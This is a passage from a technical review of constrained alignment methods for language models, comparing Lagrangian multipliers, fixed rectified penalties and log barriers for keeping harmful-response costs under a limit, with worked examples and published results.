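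Like SACPO, primal-dual DPO trains on helpfulness first. For a fixed λ, the original reference model cancels out of its second training objective, which leaves the same objective as SACPO's second stage. Primal-dual DPO adds a rule for updating λ. In the version analysed mathematically, people label some of the trained model's responses safe or unsafe. The developers estimate the expected cost from these labels, update λ and repeat the second stage.

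In practice, Du and colleagues mostly used fixed values of λ from 1 to 4. With GPT-4 as the judge, their model with λ = 3 beat SACPO, SafeDPO and the version of Huang and colleagues' method that needs no reward or cost model. It did about as well as P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, and worse than Beaver-v3. The λ = 3 model has the same objective as SACPO, so its advantage over SACPO probably comes from the choice of λ or other training settings. Beaver-v3 benefited from three rounds of data collection, but its training needed eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, while the fixed-λ models needed one with 96 gigabytes.

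Du and colleagues also report that briefly adapting λ after fixed-λ training improved the model considerably. Their detailed scores are hard to reconcile with this claim. In a test of different limits, the adapted model scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness at the limit they recommend. In another test with the same prompts and scorers, their fixed λ = 3 model scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, both better than the adapted model's scores.

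SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues (2025), has no multiplier. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method finds pairs in which people rated an unsafe response as more helpful than a safe one, swaps the winner and loser, and then runs DPO. Developers train only one model, but they can't set a numerical limit on harm. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO performed much worse than their own method.

Chittepu and colleagues compared SafeDPO with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They sampled several responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the one with the highest r − λc, using a λ calculated from the dual function. Lower values of λ broke the cost limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. According to separate reward and cost models, the chosen responses were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance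 of the methods tested. So simpler training that needs less compute is a stronger argument for calculating λ separately than the quality of the final models.

### When the network misses the closed-form policy

The calculation of λ assumes that training will produce π_λ. Li and colleagues object that a real network may be unable to represent π_λ, or that training may fail to reach it. The trained model can then end up above or below the limit even if λ was calculated correctly.

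Suppose the limit in the two-answer example is −0.1, so that the model may give answer A at most 20% of the time. The dual function gives λ = 1.027. If training achieves only 80% of the required change in the log-odds of answer A, the model will give that answer 21.8% of the time and break the limit. The one-shot method has no step to detect this. A method that measured the trained model's cost would keep raising λ, to about 1.034 if training continued to fall short by the same proportion.

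Part of this problem comes from the network's limited flexibility, which theorists describe with the parameterisation gap. This is roughly how far an arbitrary distribution over responses can be from the closest one the network can represent. For a real network, the dual problem remains convex in λ, but its optimal value can differ from that of the constrained problem. According to a theorem in *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies multipliers to models that write database queries, the parameterisation gap dominates this difference, and the two values are equal if the gap is zero.

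This is reassuring for large networks, which can represent a wide range of behaviour. But the theorem compares the best achievable values, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular DPO run will find the best model, and a small difference in value doesn't by itself ensure that the model meets the cost limit. Huang and colleagues' measurements address the objection more directly, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model and one cost model.

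Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on the one-shot method, have since accepted part of the objection. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, they acknowledge that methods without repeated updates don't reach the optimum among the models a network can represent. They propose a "multi-shot" method, which trains the model at one λ, uses the result to update λ, and trains again. They prove that this kind of method can find an optimal constrained model up to the parameterisation gap.

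Like Safe RLHF, the multi-shot method corrects λ using the trained model's behaviour, but it lets the model adjust to each λ before changing λ again. Li and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, because every update to λ requires training the model almost to its optimum. The result is still only approximate. Starting from the one-shot value of λ should reduce the number of repetitions, because that value already brought the cost close to the target in Huang and colleagues' test.

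## The case for a fixed penalty

Developers have to search for λ because a slightly wrong weight can leave the model far from the limit. If the penalty applies only above the limit, they don't need to search, because any weight above a certain size leads to the same model. They can pick a large weight and keep it fixed. This is the main argument for a fixed penalty, but it holds for only some kinds of penalty.

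### Three penalties

With a fixed weight w, developers can penalise cost in three ways:

| Penalty | Objective to maximise |
|---|---|
| Linear | J(π) − w · E[c] |
| Rectified on the average | J(π) − w · max(0, E[c] − d) |
| Rectified on each response | J(π) − w · E[max(0, c − d)] |

Unlike the linear penalty, the penalty on the average provides no incentive to make a model safer once its expected cost is below d. Rectifying each response separately penalises every response whose cost is above d and gives no credit for those below it.

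Peng and colleagues illustrate safety compensation with two responses whose costs are −10 and 5, under a limit of zero. The average cost is −2.5, so the linear penalty is −2.5w, which is a bonus, and the penalty on the average is zero. The per-response penalty is 2.5w, because the harmful response counts in full and the safe one counts as zero.

The penalties also lead to different models in the two-answer example. There, the best safe model gives the harmful answer A with probability p = 0.3, and the right multiplier is 1. These are the values of p that each penalty produces:

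| Weight w | Linear | Rectified on the average | Rectified on each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.994 |
| 1.1 | 0.055 | 0.3 | 0.977 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |

With the linear penalty, w has to be between 1 and about 1.013 for p to end up between 0.25 and 0.3. With the penalty on the average, any weight of at least 1 gives exactly 0.3. Below p = 0.3 there is no penalty, so training raises p to gain reward. Above 0.3, each increase in p adds at least as much penalty as reward, so training lowers p. A weight below 1 still lets p exceed the limit by as much as it does with the linear penalty, so the method works if the multiplier is overestimated but not if it is underestimated.

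Under the per-response penalty, the average cost never settles at its limit as w increases. At w = 1 the penalty is too weak, because switching from answer B to answer A raises the expected cost by 1 but the rectified cost by only 0.7. Once w passes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, p drops below 0.3 and keeps falling towards zero. The penalty is linear in a different cost, max(0, c − d), so the formula for the best model at a fixed λ still applies with that cost in place of c.

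Some penalties fall between linear and rectified. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty with a constant slope inside the safe region can outweigh the reward and produce policies too cautious to reach their goal. It proposes a penalty that still rewards extra safety near the limit but levels off deeper in the safe region. With w = 2 and a levelling-off scale of 0.1, this penalty gives p ≈ 0.23 in the two-answer example.

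### Why a finite weight is enough

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. Zhou and Lange (2011) explain in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* that a rectified penalty is exact for convex problems that meet Slater's condition, provided the weight is larger than every Lagrange multiplier. A neural network's training problem is not convex, so the theory covers only local solutions and needs further conditions.

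The reason is short. Let λ* be the right multiplier and J* the best J that a safe model can achieve. No model can make J − λ* · (E[c] − d) larger than J*, so a model that exceeds the limit by v has a J of at most J* + λ*v. Subtracting the penalty wv leaves at most

J* − (w − λ*) · v

This is less than J* whenever w is larger than λ*, so breaking the limit never pays.

The same formula applies when training stops early. If the penalised objective is within δ of its maximum, the model violates the constraint by at most δ/(w − λ*). With a multiplier of λ* = 1 and δ = 0.05, a weight of 1.1 allows a violation of up to 0.5, while a weight of 2 allows only 0.05. In practice, w should be well above λ*.

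Exactness depends on the kink in the penalty at the limit, where its slope changes suddenly. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) notes that an exact penalty must in general have a kink at the solution. A squared penalty, w · max(0, E[c] − d)², has no kink. It penalizes tiny violations so little that the best model always violates the limit slightly. In the two-answer example, p is about 0.35 at w = 10 and 0.305 at w = 100.

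*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) brought exact penalties to constrained policy optimisation. It presents their finite weight as an advantage over squared penalties and log barriers, whose penalty terms must grow towards infinity for unsafe solutions. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which covers autonomous driving, argues that a fixed weight is practical because developers optimise only the policy and avoid a "cumbersome" search over policy and multiplier together.

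Developers still need to know roughly how large the multiplier is. *CSPO* (2026) argues against simply choosing an enormous weight, because large penalty weights can amplify the noise in training updates and make policies too conservative. It might be better to estimate λ from the reference model's responses, as in Huang and colleagues' one-shot method, and set w to perhaps twice that value. The rectified penalty would then work despite moderate errors in the estimate.

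### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues applied the penalty on average cost to language models in October 2025. They kept most of Safe RLHF's training procedure, including PPO, the KL penalty and the term for imitating the original examples, but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight w on max(0, E[c] − d). If the average cost in a batch is above the limit d, training applies the cost update with the full weight w. Otherwise, it skips the update. They also replaced the cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe.

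Their main argument against multipliers is that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety and near-optimal reward only on average across training steps, and averaging the parameters of a large model is not possible. They add that a fixed multiplier doesn't guarantee safety. The two-answer example supports this point, since a linear penalty with a weight of 0.9 gives a model that exceeds the limit by a wide margin. But a linear penalty with exactly the right weight does give the best safe model there, so the advantage of the rectified penalty is that it still works when the weight is too high.

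Two of their other complaints are weaker. They say that developers must tune the multiplier for each prompt, but a limit on the average cost needs only one multiplier for all prompts. They also say that the tuning takes a lot of computation, but Safe RLHF's update changes only one number per step. Trying out fixed weights can take far more computation, because one full training cycle took them about 232 to 240 GPU-hours.

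#### The guarantee and its constant

Their theorem assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. The best model under the penalty then earns at least as much reward as the best safe model, and it exceeds the limit by at most ε if

w ≥ R_max / ε

The proof supposes that the violation is larger than ε, which makes the penalty larger than R_max and the penalised objective negative. The best safe model incurs no penalty, and the proof assumes its reward is at least zero, which would make it the better model. But the theorem's assumptions allow its reward to be as low as −R_max, so the two models' rewards can differ by up to 2·R_max. The condition should therefore be w ≥ 2·R_max / ε.

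For example, suppose the limit is zero, a harmless answer has reward −1 and cost 0, and a harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 0.15. For ε = 0.1, the published condition gives w = 10. Always giving the harmful answer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for always giving the harmless one. The best model under the penalty therefore exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than the theorem allows. With the corrected weight of 20, always giving the harmful answer scores −2, which is lower than the score for the harmless one.

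The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty used in training. Including it adds β times the best safe model's KL divergence to 2·R_max.

These corrections leave the basic idea intact, but the guarantee is almost uninformative for the models that Pandit and colleagues trained, which used a weight of 20 and scores clipped at 50. With R_max = 50, the published formula allows a violation of 2.5 and the corrected one allows 5. The cost is a probability and can't exceed 1, so neither bound restricts anything. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 would require a weight of 2,000. Real rewards probably cover a much narrower range than the clipping allows, and a weight just above the true multiplier would be enough, but the theorem provides no estimate of that multiplier.

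#### Choosing the weight by trial

Pandit and colleagues picked the weight by trying several values. When they let it vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) stayed unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe according to their cost model, but many became much less helpful. They settled on 20 but acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task.

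The results at a weight of 30 don't fit the theory well. If 20 was above the multiplier, raising the weight to 30 should not have changed the best model. Either 20 was too low for the penalty to be exact, or training did not get close to the best model. The second explanation would fit the objection in *CSPO* about large weights.

Their list of settings gives thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. These make sense under Safe RLHF's sign convention, where they correspond to limits of 0.4 and 0.5 on the average probability of harm. Read literally, they would be negative limits on a probability, which no model can meet, so the penalty would never switch off and would act as a linear penalty.

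#### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

In the main human evaluation, people compared the new model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. Counting ties as half a win, the new model had a win rate of 0.544 for helpfulness and 0.595 for harmlessness. These modest leads are equivalent to about 31 and 67 Elo points. Against SACPO, the two-stage DPO method, its win rate was 0.600 for helpfulness and 0.519 for harmlessness. The harmlessness result, 554 wins to 509 with 109 ties, could easily be due to chance.

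The comparison with Safe RLHF can't show whether the penalty helped, because the cost model and the optimiser changed together. The revised paper adds an experiment that separates them. Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and training objective, then had people judge its responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
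|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing the multiplier with the penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. The gains were 10.5 and 25.5 points when measured with WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team. On prompts from the researchers' own collection, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points.

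This is the most direct evidence for the fixed penalty, but some of the gain may come from the size of the weight rather than from keeping it fixed. If the multiplier runs kept the cap of 5 from Safe RLHF's public training script, they weighted cost much less than the runs with a fixed weight of 20 did. The difference would matter most with the new cost model, whose scores never exceed 1. A fairer test would allow the multiplier to rise to 20 and train long enough for it to get there.

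Pandit and colleagues also used a rectified penalty to choose between finished responses. The model writes several candidates, and the developers keep the one with the highest r − w · max(0, c − d). This penalises each response separately, because a single choice has no average to constrain. Each model wrote ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, and an expert judged 73 of the new model's selected responses both safe and helpful, compared with 44 of Safe RLHF's. Because the candidates came from different models, the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

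### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) apply the per-response penalty during training. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), is meant to prevent safety compensation.

The method can't simply rectify PPO's cost advantage, because a harmful response can have a favourable advantage if the critic expected something even more harmful. RePO therefore uses the cost model's score to divide each batch into safe and unsafe responses. For safe responses, the update follows the reward advantage alone. For unsafe responses, it combines the reward and cost advantages as Safe RLHF does. The weight λ on cost starts at 1 and changes after every batch:

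λ_new = min(λ_old + α · average of max(0, c), λ_max)

The average in this formula is never negative, so λ never falls. It stops rising only when every response in a batch is safe or when it reaches the cap λ_max. Peng and colleagues stress that λ is a penalty weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.

For Alpaca-7B, α was 0.1 and the cap was 15. The model's average cost on test prompts before training was 6.24, so the average of max(0, c) must be at least that high. If the cost stayed there, λ would reach the cap within 23 updates, but the cost falls during training, so λ rises more slowly. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed penalty, and cost has 94% of the weight in updates on unsafe responses.

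RePO needs a cap because no finite penalty weight can meet the strict limit. In the two-answer example, the KL penalty means that removing the last traces of answer A takes larger and larger weights, and no finite weight brings p to zero. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a similar problem with limits on individual situations in control tasks. If the multiplier for a very dangerous situation tends to infinity, a finite penalty gives only an approximate solution, which that method corrects in a second stage. RePO has no second stage, but the remaining risk can still be tiny, such as 0.0001 at w = 2.

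#### Results on two models

Peng and colleagues first tested safety compensation by training Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. The model's average cost started above the limit on one set, near it on another and below it on the third. They used batches of 128 responses and repeated the training with five random seeds. By the last steps, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF's average constraint, compared with only a few under RePO.

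This is good evidence that a limit on the average can leave many harmful responses. It is weaker evidence against multipliers, because Safe RLHF's multiplier was meant to limit only the average. Developers could also put a multiplier on the average of max(0, c), or on the rate of harmful responses, as Han did. In the first case, safe responses could not cancel out harmful ones, and in the second, they could not make up for a rate above the limit.

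In the main experiment, they compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model that they first fine-tuned on Alpaca's training examples. The first three columns of results come from the same reward and cost models that RePO used in training. The last gives GPT-4o's judgements on about 500 prompts:

| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
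|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
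| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models by either measure, and it did not reduce the reward. The Safe RLHF rows also show that safe responses compensate for unsafe ones in the average cost of finished models. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet more than 9% of responses exceeded that limit.

GPT-4o's safety ratings varied by type of prompt. It rated 94% of RePO's Alpaca responses safe on a sample from the Safe RLHF team's test set, but only 49% on prompts about physical safety. SACPO did better than RePO on controversial topics, where 80.5% of its responses were rated safe, compared with 67.5% of RePO's.

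Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectifier alone, but the training runs differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, other teams had trained and publicly released the Safe RLHF and SACPO models. For Llama 3.2-3B, Peng's team trained all three models, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. The team also scaled RePO's reward signal to a twentieth of its normal size while leaving the cost signal unchanged, and they list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. This gave safety more influence in RePO's updates on unsafe responses, regardless of the rectifier's effect.

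## The case for a barrier

A fixed penalty needs a weight large enough to cancel the gain from breaking the limit, and the Lagrangian method takes time to find its weight. A log barrier calculates the weight on cost from how far the model currently is below the limit, so developers don't have to guess the weight or wait for it to adjust. The barrier also penalizes rising cost before the model reaches the limit, whereas a rectified penalty on the average cost starts only after the model has crossed it.

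### A multiplier with nothing to learn

The barrier method maximises J(π) + μ · log(m), where the margin m is d − E[c]. A small change in the margin changes log(m) by 1/m times as much, and any rise in the expected cost lowers the margin by the same amount. Training therefore follows the gradient

∇J − (μ/m) · ∇E[c]

where ∇ stands for how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The Lagrangian method follows ∇J − λ · ∇E[c], so μ/m does the work of λ and is known as the implied multiplier. With μ = 0.01, it is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, 1 at a margin of 0.01 and 10 at a margin of 0.001.

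The barrier's weight has no starting value or step size of its own. If the margin halves, the weight doubles in the same training step, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier can take many updates to double. Dhillon and colleagues, who use a barrier to fine-tune language models, prefer it partly because they found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

Developers still have to choose μ, but this is easier than choosing a penalty weight. If a retrained cost model doubled every score, developers would have to change a fixed penalty weight, but they could keep the same μ if the limit were zero. Every margin m would double, and log(2m) equals log(m) plus a constant, which doesn't affect which model is best.

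The value of μ also limits how much J can be lost by using the barrier. The multiplier times the margin, λ · m, is zero at the exact solution of the constrained problem and μ at the barrier's solution, where λ is the implied multiplier. If the problem is concave, the barrier's best model also maximises J + λ · m with λ held at that implied value. Every safe model has a margin of at least zero, so none can exceed the J of the barrier's best model by more than μ. Developers who can accept losing 0.05 of J can therefore set μ to 0.05. With several constraints, the possible loss is μ times their number. A neural network's training problem is not concave, so for language models this bound is only a guide.

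### The barrier in the two-answer example

In the two-answer example, the margin is 0.3 − p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer A. The barrier's solution is the p at which the slope of J equals the implied multiplier:

1 − 0.05 · ln[ (p / (1 − p)) / (0.3 / 0.7) ] = μ / (0.3 − p)

| μ | p | Margin | Implied multiplier μ/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.251 | 0.049 | 1.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 1.002 |
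| 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

The right multiplier is 1, and the barrier's effective weight comes close to that for every μ in the table. A fivefold change in μ moves p by only 0.04, whereas changing a linear penalty's weight from 0.9 to 1.1 moved p from 0.76 to 0.055. The barrier is less sensitive because its weight depends on p. With μ = 0.01, the weight is 0.5 at p = 0.28, which is less than the slope of J, so training raises p. At p = 0.295 the weight is 2, so training lowers p.

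The drawback is that the model stops short of the limit by roughly μ divided by the right multiplier. With μ = 0.05, J is 0.250 instead of the best possible 0.300, a reduction just within the bound of 0.05.

The reference model lies exactly on the limit, so training with a strict barrier would have to start from a safer model, such as one with p = 0.2. The KL penalty could still measure drift from the original reference model.

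Even if training starts in the safe region, a large enough step can jump over the barrier, although the barrier grows without limit at the boundary. At p = 0.2 with μ = 0.01, the implied multiplier is only 0.1 and the objective rises by 0.93 per unit of p. If training moved p by 0.12 times that slope, p would jump to 0.311, outside the safe region.

### From interior-point methods to reinforcement learning

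Log barriers come from interior-point methods, optimisation algorithms that approach the solution from inside the safe region. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) describe the classical procedure in *Constrained Deep Networks*. Phase I looks for a safe starting point by reducing the worst violation. Phase II maximises the objective with the barrier, then repeats this with a smaller μ each time, starting from the previous solution. Starting with a tiny μ would bring the solution closer to the limit straight away, but the gradient would change so sharply near the limit that the problem would be hard to solve.

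Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) brought the barrier to constrained reinforcement learning with *IPO*. Their method, interior-point policy optimization, adds a log barrier for each constraint to PPO's objective. They tested it on simulated robots and a grid world, with ten random seeds per experiment. They found it easier to tune than a Lagrangian method, whose results depended on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Raising μ reliably lowered both reward and cost, so a binary search could find a suitable value.

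In one task, a simulated robot collects apples and tries to avoid bombs. When Liu and colleagues loosened the limit to an average of one bomb per game, the barrier-trained robot still collected only about 0.25 bombs per game, and it earned almost the same reward as a robot trained without a limit. A barrier always gives some weight to reducing the constrained quantity, here the number of bombs, even when it is well below the limit. The extra safety barely reduced reward in this task because avoiding bombs hardly interfered with collecting apples.

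However, their algorithm has no phase I. A randomly initialised robot collected about 0.8 bombs per game, so under the stricter limit of 0.1 used in other runs, it would have started where the logarithm is undefined. The method also uses a fixed learning rate, which does not prevent an update from crossing the barrier.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved the step-size problem. They wanted an algorithm that could tune a working machine or robot without ever trying an unsafe setting. Let b be the rate at which the margin changes as the parameters move in the direction of the update, and let K be an upper bound on how fast that rate can itself change. Moving a distance s can then reduce the margin by at most b·s + K·s²/2. Their rule limits the distance to

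s ≤ m / (2b + √(K·m))

which keeps the loss to at most half the margin. If K is zero, for example, the longest allowed step is m/(2b), which uses up exactly half. In the two-answer example, with p treated as the parameter, p could rise from 0.2 to at most 0.25, then to 0.275 and then to 0.2875. However many steps follow, none can cross the limit.

The rule requires a safe starting point and a known value of K. It also requires more measurements when the margin is small, because noise then does more damage. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and proves that, with high probability, every policy during training is safe and the last one is close to optimal. To get within ε of the best reward, the algorithm needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. The best comparable method,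 which guarantees safety only on average over training, needs about 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the safer algorithm therefore needs about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

Log barriers are easy to confuse with control barrier functions, another common tool in safe robotics. As Kushwaha and Biron (2025) explain in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, a control barrier function defines a set of safe states, and the controller must keep the system inside that set at all times. A log barrier on expected cost only keeps the average cost below a limit.

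### A barrier for unsafe models

Phase I is a serious obstacle for neural networks. With many constraints, finding a safe network can be as hard as the original problem, which Kervadec and colleagues give as the reason that earlier work on deep image networks avoided log barriers. They removed the need for phase I by extending the barrier beyond the boundary as a straight line. In the notation used here, the relaxed log barrier is

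- μ · log(m), if m ≥ s
- (μ/s) · m − μ + μ · log(s), if m < s

The two pieces have the same height and slope at m = s. With s = μ², the choice that both Kervadec and Dhillon's teams make, the weight on cost is

μ / max(m, μ²)

Outside the safe region, the slope is 1/μ, so the relaxed barrier is a linear penalty for an unsafe model. Unlike the rectified penalty in the previous section, it still has a slope once the model is within the limit, and that slope shrinks gradually as the margin grows.

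Relaxing the barrier leaves the solution unchanged whenever the implied multiplier λ is less than 1/μ. The strict barrier's solution has a margin of μ/λ, which in that case lies on the part of the curve that relaxation does not alter. In the two-answer example with μ = 0.05, λ is about 1 and 1/μ is 20, so the relaxed barrier also gives p = 0.251. Unlike with the strict barrier, training can start from the reference model, where the relaxed barrier puts a weight of 20 on cost and pushes p down.

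Kervadec and colleagues tested the relaxed barrier on image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. The networks had few or no labelled pixels and learned mainly from constraints on properties such as the object's size and position. On a synthetic test that constrained both size and position, the barrier scored 0.945 out of 1 for overlap with the correct region. A standard Lagrangian method scored 0.005, and the same method with rectified constraints scored 0.798.

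Their explanation is that a rectified penalty is zero for any constraint that currently holds, so while training repairs one violated constraint, it can break another and then have to repair that one. A barrier pushes back before the second constraint breaks. This argument could matter for language models with limits on both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests. It is weaker when there is only one limit, and the segmentation results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with noisy scores.

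### L3Ms

Dhillon and colleagues applied the relaxed barrier to language models in *L3Ms*, presented at ICLR in 2025. They replace the usual objective J with that of supervised fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce example answers while keeping its average scores on chosen qualities above set minimums. This merges two stages of training into one and needs no KL penalty, so developers don't have to keep a copy of the reference model in memory.

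Following the classical procedure, they shrink μ during training, but they take only one step at each value instead of solving each problem fully. In their experiments, μ falls exponentially from 1 to 0.000001. With a single constraint, the schedule would be:

| Share of training completed | μ | Weight on a violated constraint (1/μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 0.01 | 100 |
| Two thirds | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
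| All | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

With several constraints, they divide each weight by the number of constraints.

The limit is therefore soft at first. If the right multiplier were 5, the weight on cost could not reach it until μ fell to 0.2, and a model that started inside the safe region could drift out before then. As μ keeps falling, the weight on a violated constraint exceeds any plausible multiplier, and the method resembles a fixed penalty with a very large weight, except that the weight grows gradually. The weight on a constraint that holds with a stable margin shrinks towards zero along with μ, as complementary slackness requires.

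Such large weights could make training unstable. *CSPO* points out that a sharper barrier has steeper gradients near the boundary. Dhillon and colleagues use gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down any gradient longer than a set maximum, in their case 1. If they added the task and constraint gradients together before clipping, the larger one could overwhelm the other. Instead, they flip a fair coin at each step to choose between improving the task and enforcing the constraints, and they clip each gradient separately. Each step then takes only half the computation, so the total stays about the same.

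Gradient clipping and the coin flip both limit what the barrier can do. Once the constraint gradient is longer than 1, clipping cancels any further increase in its size, so a weight of a million does not make the step a million times larger. More importantly, task steps don't depend on the margin, so one can carry the model over the limit, and the barrier has no effect until the coin next selects a constraint step. The margin used to set the weight is also a moving average over recent batches, so it lags slightly behind the model.

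One experiment avoids the problem of errors in a learned scorer, because it constrains the length of responses, which a program can count exactly. Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 340,000 instructional conversations, with both a lower and an upper limit on average length. Without limits, its responses averaged 121.6 tokens. These are the results for four different ranges:

| Required average length | Measured average length | Loss on example answers |
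|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the example answers, and it was 0.805 without limits. So the barrier met every limit while barely hurting task performance. It did the same with four narrower ranges, each 12.5 tokens wide. Length is easier to control than harmfulness, but the experiment shows that the schedule and the coin flip can work together in a full training run. In a separate test with learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the barrier also met the limits and had a lower task loss than learned multipliers.

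These results matter because no theorem covers the method. Researchers have proved that taking one step per value of μ converges for some simpler problems, such as those in which each parameter has its own fixed range, but Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for language models trained this way.

### ZO-LBPG

Chen and colleagues (November 2026) want a stronger guarantee than a safe final model. Under their definition of safe exploration, every model that an algorithm runs to collect data must satisfy the constraints, including any altered copies it runs only to find the direction of the next update. They argue that developers may evaluate, inspect or even deploy models from the middle of training.

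Their algorithm, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), uses a strict barrier and no learned reward or cost model. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates gradients by comparing outputs. Each training step has four parts:

1. The current model writes a set of responses, and several people judge whether each one is acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive judgements into a score relative to the threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% approval means that the response is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, on the safe side. The average over responses gives the margin, from which the algorithm subtracts an allowance for error.
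2. For each of many responses, the algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly in a new random direction and generates a second response to the same prompt. People say which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless. The share of votes for each response gives an estimated difference in score.
3. The algorithm multiplies each random direction by the difference in score that it produced, averages the results and rescales them. Directions that improved the responses count positively and directions that made them worse count negatively, so the average points along the gradient. The algorithm does this for helpfulness and for harmlessness, then combines the two using the weight μ/m.
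4. The model moves along the combined gradient, but only as far as the half-margin rule allows. A further limit keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to improve.

Two details make the estimated gradients accurate enough to certify an individual step. First, both responses in a pair are sampled with the same random numbers, so they are identical until the parameter shift changes a word. This removes most of the random variation between them. Second, the pairs in a step use more than one random direction. Earlier algorithms of this kind used a single direction for all the pairs in a step, which gives an estimate that is right on average over many steps but can point far from the true gradient in any one of them.

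#### The safety theorem

The half-margin rule alone would let repeated halving shrink the margin towards zero, and measuring the margin accurately enough to take another safe step would require more and more human judgements. Chen and colleagues prove that the barrier prevents this. When the smallest margin falls below a certain multiple of μ, the barrier influences the update more than the reward does. With one constraint, the margin then stops shrinking. With several, the product of the small margins stops shrinking, so they cannot all approach zero together.

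If δ is the chance that the estimates in one step are too inaccurate, the theorem holds over T steps with a probability of at least 1 − Tδ. For 300 steps and δ = 0.0001, that is 97%. It guarantees that

- every model reached during training has a margin of at least a·μ on each constraint
- every shifted copy has a margin of at least a·μ/2

The constant a depends on the number of constraints and on how easily the model can move away from the boundary. The theorem's formula gives a value of at most 1/12 for one constraint and at most about 0.00001 for three. The guaranteed margin can therefore be tiny, but any positive margin is enough for safety, which here still refers only to the average cost.

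#### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the starting model is known to satisfy every constraint with some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest using a supervised fine-tuned model, which is reasonable for many current models but not all. Alpaca-7B, the starting point for Safe RLHF, would not qualify under a limit of zero. Developers would first have to make it safe by another method, and the theorem would not cover that stage.

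The algorithm also requires a value for how strongly the model's average scores can respond to changes in its parameters. Nobody has an exact value for a large language model, so developers have to estimate it. If their estimate is too low, the half-margin rule may allow steps that are too long, and if it is too high, training will be slower than necessary.

The theorem also assumes that wherever some margins are small, a single change to the parameters would increase all of them at no less than a fixed rate. Ni and Kamgarpour construct an example in which this condition fails and the policy gets exponentially close to the boundary as μ shrinks, despite the barrier. A language model could fail the condition if it were near its limits on both harm and refusals, and every change that reduced one increased the other.

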